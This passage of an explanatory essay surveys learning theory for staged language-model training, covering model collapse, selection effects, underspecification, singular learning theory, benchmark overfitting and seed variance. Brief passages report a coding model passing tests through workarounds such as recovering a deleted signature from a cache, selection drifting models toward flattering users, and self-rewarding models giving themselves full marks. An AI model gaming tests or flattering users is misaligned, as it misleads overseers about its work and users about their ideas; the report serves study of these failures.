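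The result is similar under the performative view. If every training set contains a fixed share of original data, say 10%, ε falls from 1 to 0.9, and each generation moves the average 10% of the way back to the original. Pipelines that mix human and synthetic text, as K2-Horizon's does with trillions of tokens, are closer to this case than to the bell-curve example.

It helps to know which text people wrote and which text models wrote. DCLM's pool stops before 2023 and so contains little text from chatbots, but later web crawls may contain more. In Armstrong's tests, a classifier separated generated passages from human ones almost perfectly, even after another model had rewritten the generated ones. The human passages were all extracts from company filings, while the generated ones were summaries, which must have made the task easier. Accuracy at identifying which model wrote a passage fell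 from 98.7% to 53.1% when another model paraphrased the text, and to 29.0% when it imitated the style of the filings. Estimates of how much of the web AI has written depend on applying detectors like these to far more varied text.

### Choosing which outputs to keep

Developers rarely reuse a model's output without selecting from it, and the effect depends on the criterion. Armstrong tested one method that kept the passages whose source was hardest for a classifier to identify, and another that kept those most predictable to a second language model. Perplexity rose by 7.37 points per generation with the first and 7.54 with the second, practically the same as with random selection. However, the experiment was small and could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. Predictability had been a fairly good filter for DCLM's web pages, which contained plenty of junk.

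Selection by people has a much stronger effect. Damien Ferbach and colleagues analysed it in 2024 with a model in which people see several outputs, choose one with a probability that rises with its reward r, and the next generation trains on the chosen ones. If people choose from many outputs at a time, one round changes the distribution to

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp( r(x) ) / Zₜ

This is the exponential tilt from preference training, with Zₜ in place of Z(x) and β = 1. Running t rounds is equivalent to a single tilt with β = 1/t. The loop therefore optimises for people's preferences even if nobody has set up a reward, and β restrains the model less with every round. Suppose that half of a model's responses flatter the user, and that people choose a flattering response over a non-flattering one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. After 10 rounds, 73% of responses flatter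 the user, and after 50 rounds more than 99% do. Mixing in original data limits this drift, as it does with model collapse.

Such selection also happens outside the laboratory. Image generators often show several pictures and let the user pick one to enlarge, and people are more likely to post the pictures they like. A later model trained on images from the web then learns from these choices. Meta's procedure selects outputs deliberately. For each prompt sampled from user traffic, a model generates several responses, and the one with the highest reward goes into the next fine-tuning set if it scores above a threshold.

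Checking whether output is correct avoids relying on taste. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. To create one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase. The model must then rebuild the feature, and the codebase's tests determine the reward. However many tasks models write, the tests tie the reward to whether the code works, much as the true outcome did in Kongsilp's shop.

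A model can pass a test without doing the intended task. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface. The tests could not distinguish these workarounds from ordinary programming, but Cursor found them by using AI agents to monitor the training runs.

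## What learning theory can say about training in stages

The classical bound still holds for a finished model, as long as the model is used on data like the test data. Pipelines break the bound's assumptions in different ways, so the results that can replace it are separate and mostly narrower. For example, Dohmatob and colleagues calculated the error of a simple learner trained on selected data, and "Performative Prediction" gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges when a model influences the data it is later trained on.

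A developer can manage several objectives if each one can be tested. Testing a finished model on ten behaviours instead of one, with 10,000 fresh examples for each, widens the margin of error only from 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points, because the 2/δ in the formula becomes 20/δ. The formula doesn't cover behaviours that nobody thought to test, such as mentioning goblins.

### Many models fit the same data

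*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. Those models may behave differently on other kinds of data. Which one the developer gets can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights or the order of the training examples.

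McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

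A test can miss this. Suppose one model uses word order, another only checks whether the two sentences share the same words, and they disagree on one ordinary example in a thousand. A test of 10,000 examples contains about ten such cases, so the two scores differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a plain mismatch between training data and use, where every copy should learn the same wrong lesson. In a staged pipeline, chance effects of an early stage can also persist through later ones. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that which harmful prompts a safety-trained model failed to refuse depended much more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data.

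### Weighing fit against complexity

*Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, gives a rule for which of several solutions a learner should favour. It studies Bayesian inference, where every setting of the weights has a probability and the data update it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the theory to AI alignment. Each solution u, together with the weights around it, has a cost of approximately

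n · L(u) + λ(u) · log n

Here n is the number of examples, L(u) is the average loss per example, and λ(u) is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. The solution with the lowest cost is the most probable.

The coefficient measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the required loss falls. In a model with a single weight w, if the loss rises as w², the weights within 0.0001 of the best loss span an interval 0.02 wide. If it rises as w⁴, the interval is 0.2 wide. In general, the volume of such weights shrinks as ε^λ, where ε is the permitted excess loss, so λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. With n examples, the data can rule out weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the best. This leaves a volume of about n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n. Simple solutions therefore have broad basins and a low λ.

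Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 30:

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution | Cost of the accurate solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 579 | 707 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,276 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 51,115 | 50,345 | Accurate |

The simple solution is favoured while n/log n is below the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which here is 20/0.01 = 2,000. The preference switches at about 19,800 examples.

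Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution could be a shortcut and the complex one what the developer intended. Training could then favour the shortcut for a long time, even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. If the two solutions fit the data equally well, only the second term separates them, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also notes. More data of the same kind then increases the simple solution's advantage, so the developer needs examples on which the two solutions behave differently.

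The theorem has substantial limits. Gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights, and the formula omits smaller terms that matter when n is small. Some evidence suggests that the pattern holds anyway. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers learning linear regression first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised. A preference for simplicity therefore isn't always harmful.

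A more awkward limitation for staged training is that earlier learning can enter the formula only through the *prior*, the probabilities of different weights before any data arrive. The prior's contribution is one of the smaller terms because it doesn't grow with n, but it can still be large. If earlier training had made the simple solution e²⁰⁰ times as probable at the outset, the switch in the example would come at about 41,000 examples. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 would be too small with or without this change to the prior.

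Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to data that depend on the model. They replace the loss with *regret*, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the model's own. The attempts may come from earlier versions of the model, and each one counts in proportion to

P(attempt | weights under consideration) / P(attempt | weights that produced it)

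If the weights under consideration would make an attempt three times as often, that attempt counts three times. Elliott and colleagues proved that a similar trade-off applies in this case, which predicts that RL should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

They tested the prediction on an agent looking for cheese on a grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Early in training, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and eventually it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and estimated complexity rose.

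A coding agent's attempts are far longer, which makes the correction for older data unreliable. If the new weights make each of the 100 actions in an attempt 10% more likely, that attempt is counted 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times, so a few attempts can dominate the estimate.

### Two stages in one calculation

The theory above treats training as one continuous process. In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (ICML 2026), Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni instead solve a model with separate pretraining and post-training stages.

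Each problem contains a list of pairs (x, y), where y = w · x for a hidden vector w that the model has to work out. Pretraining, post-training and the final test differ in how much the inputs x vary in each direction. The model is a single simplified attention layer. Given a long list of pairs, it effectively computes w multiplied by the variance of the inputs, then applies a learned multiplier. Pretraining therefore teaches it to divide by the pretraining variance.

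Suppose the pretraining inputs have a variance of 0.1 in a rare direction and 1 in a common one, so the multipliers are 10 and 1. At test time the variance in the rare direction is 1.1. The model's estimate there is 10 × 1.1 = 11 times the true value, while its estimate in the common direction is correct.

SFT supplies worked solutions that cover a fraction η of the remaining distance to w at each step. One theorem gives the multipliers that fit these solutions and stay as close as possible to the pretrained ones:

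M = ηΩΦ⁺ + Γ₀⁻¹(I − ΦΦ⁺)

Ω holds the correct answers, Φ holds the model's measurements on the fine-tuning problems, Γ₀⁻¹ holds the pretrained multipliers, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. ΦΦ⁺ picks out the directions that the fine-tuning problems cover. Fine-tuning therefore overwrites the pretrained multipliers in those directions and leaves them unchanged in all others.

A second theorem shows that gradient descent reaches this solution from the pretrained weights. With a suitable learning rate, each step shrinks the remaining distance by at least the fraction s_min/s_max, where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest nonzero eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ. If the eigenvalue for the least-covered direction is a hundredth of that for the best-covered one, 69 steps are enough to halve the distance.

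Now let η be 0.5. If the fine-tuning inputs vary only in the rare direction, with a variance of 0.55, the new multiplier is 0.5/0.55 = 0.91, and 0.91 × 1.1 = 1. The model has learned the rare direction and kept the common one. But if the inputs also have a small, irrelevant variance of 0.01 in the common direction, enough data will change the multiplier in that direction from 1 to 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the model will lose what it had already learned there.

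In simulations with 400 directions, the error fell and then rose as the number of SFT problems grew. When the interference was strong, even very large datasets never matched the best small one. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that SFT datasets should be small, high in quality and hard for the pretrained model. This broadly fits the mathematics study in which 1,000 selected examples worked about as well as the full 59,000, but Tülu 3 used about a million examples, so keeping SFT datasets small can't be a general rule.

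The stand-in for RL penalises only the final answer after k steps of working. Each step multiplies the error in a given direction by some factor ρ. In the rare direction of the example, ρ is |1 − 11| = 10, so three steps turn an error of 1 into 1,000. The curvature of the loss grows roughly as k²ρ^(2k−2), which for k = 3 is 90,000 when ρ = 10 and 0.56 when ρ = 0.5. Training on a new task therefore needs a very small learning rate, while a task the model has partly learned is much easier to improve.

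In experiments, real RL also works best on partly learned tasks, but for nearly the opposite reason. In the theory, the training signal includes the correct answer, so a bad failure causes an enormous update, whereas in real RL a problem on which every attempt fails causes no update. Javanmard and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out sampling and policy gradients. They found the same effects of dataset size in a GPT-2-style network with 9.5 million parameters, but on the same regression task.

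### Choosing a recipe by its benchmark score

Developers rarely train one recipe and stop. They try several and keep the one with the best score, which makes that score partly a matter of luck. The reasoning behind the classical bound covers this too, with K recipes in place of |H| rules. If the developer fixes all K before looking at any results, then with probability 1 − δ every score lies within

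√( (ln K + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

of the true value, where n is the number of benchmark questions. For 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 points for one recipe, 6.4 for a hundred and 8.0 for ten thousand.

This guarantee covers only the recipes on the original list. A developer who uses each score to design the next recipe may end up with one that wasn't on the list, so the bound has to cover every recipe that could have emerged. If each of K results amounts to one yes-or-no answer, there are up to 2^K sequences of answers, and ln K in the bound becomes K · ln 2. With K = 100, the margin grows from 6.4 points to 19.

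An extreme case shows that the extra error can be real. Take a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and fill in answer sheets at random. One person submits the sheet with the highest score. Another reverses every sheet that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote on each question. These are their expected scores:

| Random sheets | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
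| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

On new questions, both would get 50%.

No sensible developer would do this on purpose, but combining many small changes because each one raised the same score is a milder version of it. An AI agent that sees its scores after every attempt, as in the data-curation experiments of Kang and colleagues, also chooses adaptively. The bound describes the worst case, and a higher score can still reflect a real improvement. The simplest way to check is to test the chosen recipe on questions that played no part in the choice.

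Picking the training runs that score best can also gain almost nothing. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuned copies of the smaller BERT model. The 15% that did best on one set of examples were only 0.09% better than average on another. Copies of the larger BERT differed much more in their true accuracy, so choosing among them was more meaningful.

### Forecasting what RL can add

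Knowing before RL starts whether it will work would save a lot of computation. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements of the base model. *Full-solution support* is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably it carries out each necessary step when told which step to do, scored by its least reliable step.

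If both are high, Qu predicts that RL will make existing solutions more frequent. If the model can do the steps but almost never completes a solution, RL may also need examples that combine them. If the model can't do the steps, the developer should teach them first, for instance in mid-training.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of single operations and combinations, then gave all of them the same RL on problems that combined the two. These are the percentages of single attempts that succeeded, before and after RL:

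| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Full-solution support predicted most of these results. The exception is Gemma after training on F and G, which solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each before RL, yet improved greatly. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once before RL. If it solved each of those exactly once, and the test problems were equally hard, it would solve none of the 150 test problems nearly two times in three. A lack of successes in a small sample is therefore rather weak evidence that RL will fail.

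Primitive coverage did worse. The models in the second row scored close to zero on G alone but still learned the combinations, while two models with perfect scores on both operations learned none of them. Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage adds anything to the first measurement.

The results suggest that a few unnoticed successes at the start could explain why models learned new combinations through RL in Yuan and colleagues' work but not in Krishnamurthy and colleagues'. They don't show how a model's character will change. Trait Selection Decomposition addresses such changes, but it measures the pressures at work during RL.

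### Chance between runs

Even a good forecast can only give a range if identical recipes produce different models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. The models became more alike early in training, diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Small models never completed the last phase, and predictions for rare words stayed less consistent across seeds than those for common words.

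*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) showed how much chance can change a model when its reward has no external standard. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B with RL on 2,400 prompts, mostly about AI risk, moral dilemmas and the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

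The trained models ended up with quite different personas. Some claimed human-like feelings, one kind expressed love for the universe, another was a Party loyalist, and others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense or said their own answers deserved full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba, but the trained versions called themselves anything from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to be conscious, although a lot of those answered yes to any question.

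An urn with one red and one blue ball illustrates how identical starting points can lead to very different outcomes. If we repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour, then after 100 draws every number of added red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely, because early draws change the odds of all later ones. Chance early in training may have a similar effect on a model that rewards what it already tends to say.

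Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Ordinary RL has a fixed grader, which should make runs differ less. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models on mixtures of political answers, repeating each procedure with three seeds. The typical spread between seeds was only 0.012 to 0.076 on a score of agreement with Democratic positions. The paper suggests that RL adds some randomness of its own, since attempts at the same prompts earn different rewards.

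Smaller differences still matter when researchers compare recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when one fine-tuning recipe was repeated with new seeds, the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually reflect. The total variance is then about three times the sampling variance, so the error bar for a single run should be √3, or about 1.7, times as wide. Tice and colleagues, the protein-model study and NVIDIA's mid-training comparisons all had one run per condition, so the smaller differences they found may be due to variation between runs.

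### Open questions, and the case for testing alone

UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* asks whether neural networks have *critical periods*, as brains do. Some abilities might have to develop at a certain point in training, while a model could learn others at any time. The agenda also asks whether models form most of their goals in such a period. Liu and colleagues found that adding code data late in training could not make up for a late start. This hints at critical periods, but a finding about coding skill may tell us little about how goals form.

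Another question is how quickly models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning, and whether that rate has a provable upper limit. The agenda reports no known earlier work on this. The inequality that Liu and colleagues use limits how much average loss can rise in one training step. This falls short of what a developer needs, because a model could start complying with a rare kind of harmful request while its average loss hardly changed.

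Another question in the agenda is how to extend theories of supervised learning to RL, where the data shift as the model improves. Elliott and colleagues offer a partial answer, though so far they have tested it only on a grid.

Some researchers doubt that alignment needs such a theory. Their best argument is that machine learning reached its present capabilities with almost no theory of how a model's internal structure determines its generalisation. Engineers tried things and kept what worked. Underspecification doesn't refute this view, since D'Amour and colleagues recommend more testing, with *stress tests* that probe specific behaviours outside the usual data. The investigations of goblins, flattery and date confusion also relied on counting, comparison and retraining, and none of the theorems here would have predicted those behaviours.

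Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that trial and error becomes dangerous when a technology moves far outside familiar conditions. Tinkerers built the early steam engines, but rising pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents, and making the engines safe required thermodynamics. Their comparison is a good argument for having a theory, and it applies fairly strongly to models that act in situations no test has covered. It gives less reason to expect a theory in time to prevent accidents, because the steam engine accidents happened before the theory was available.
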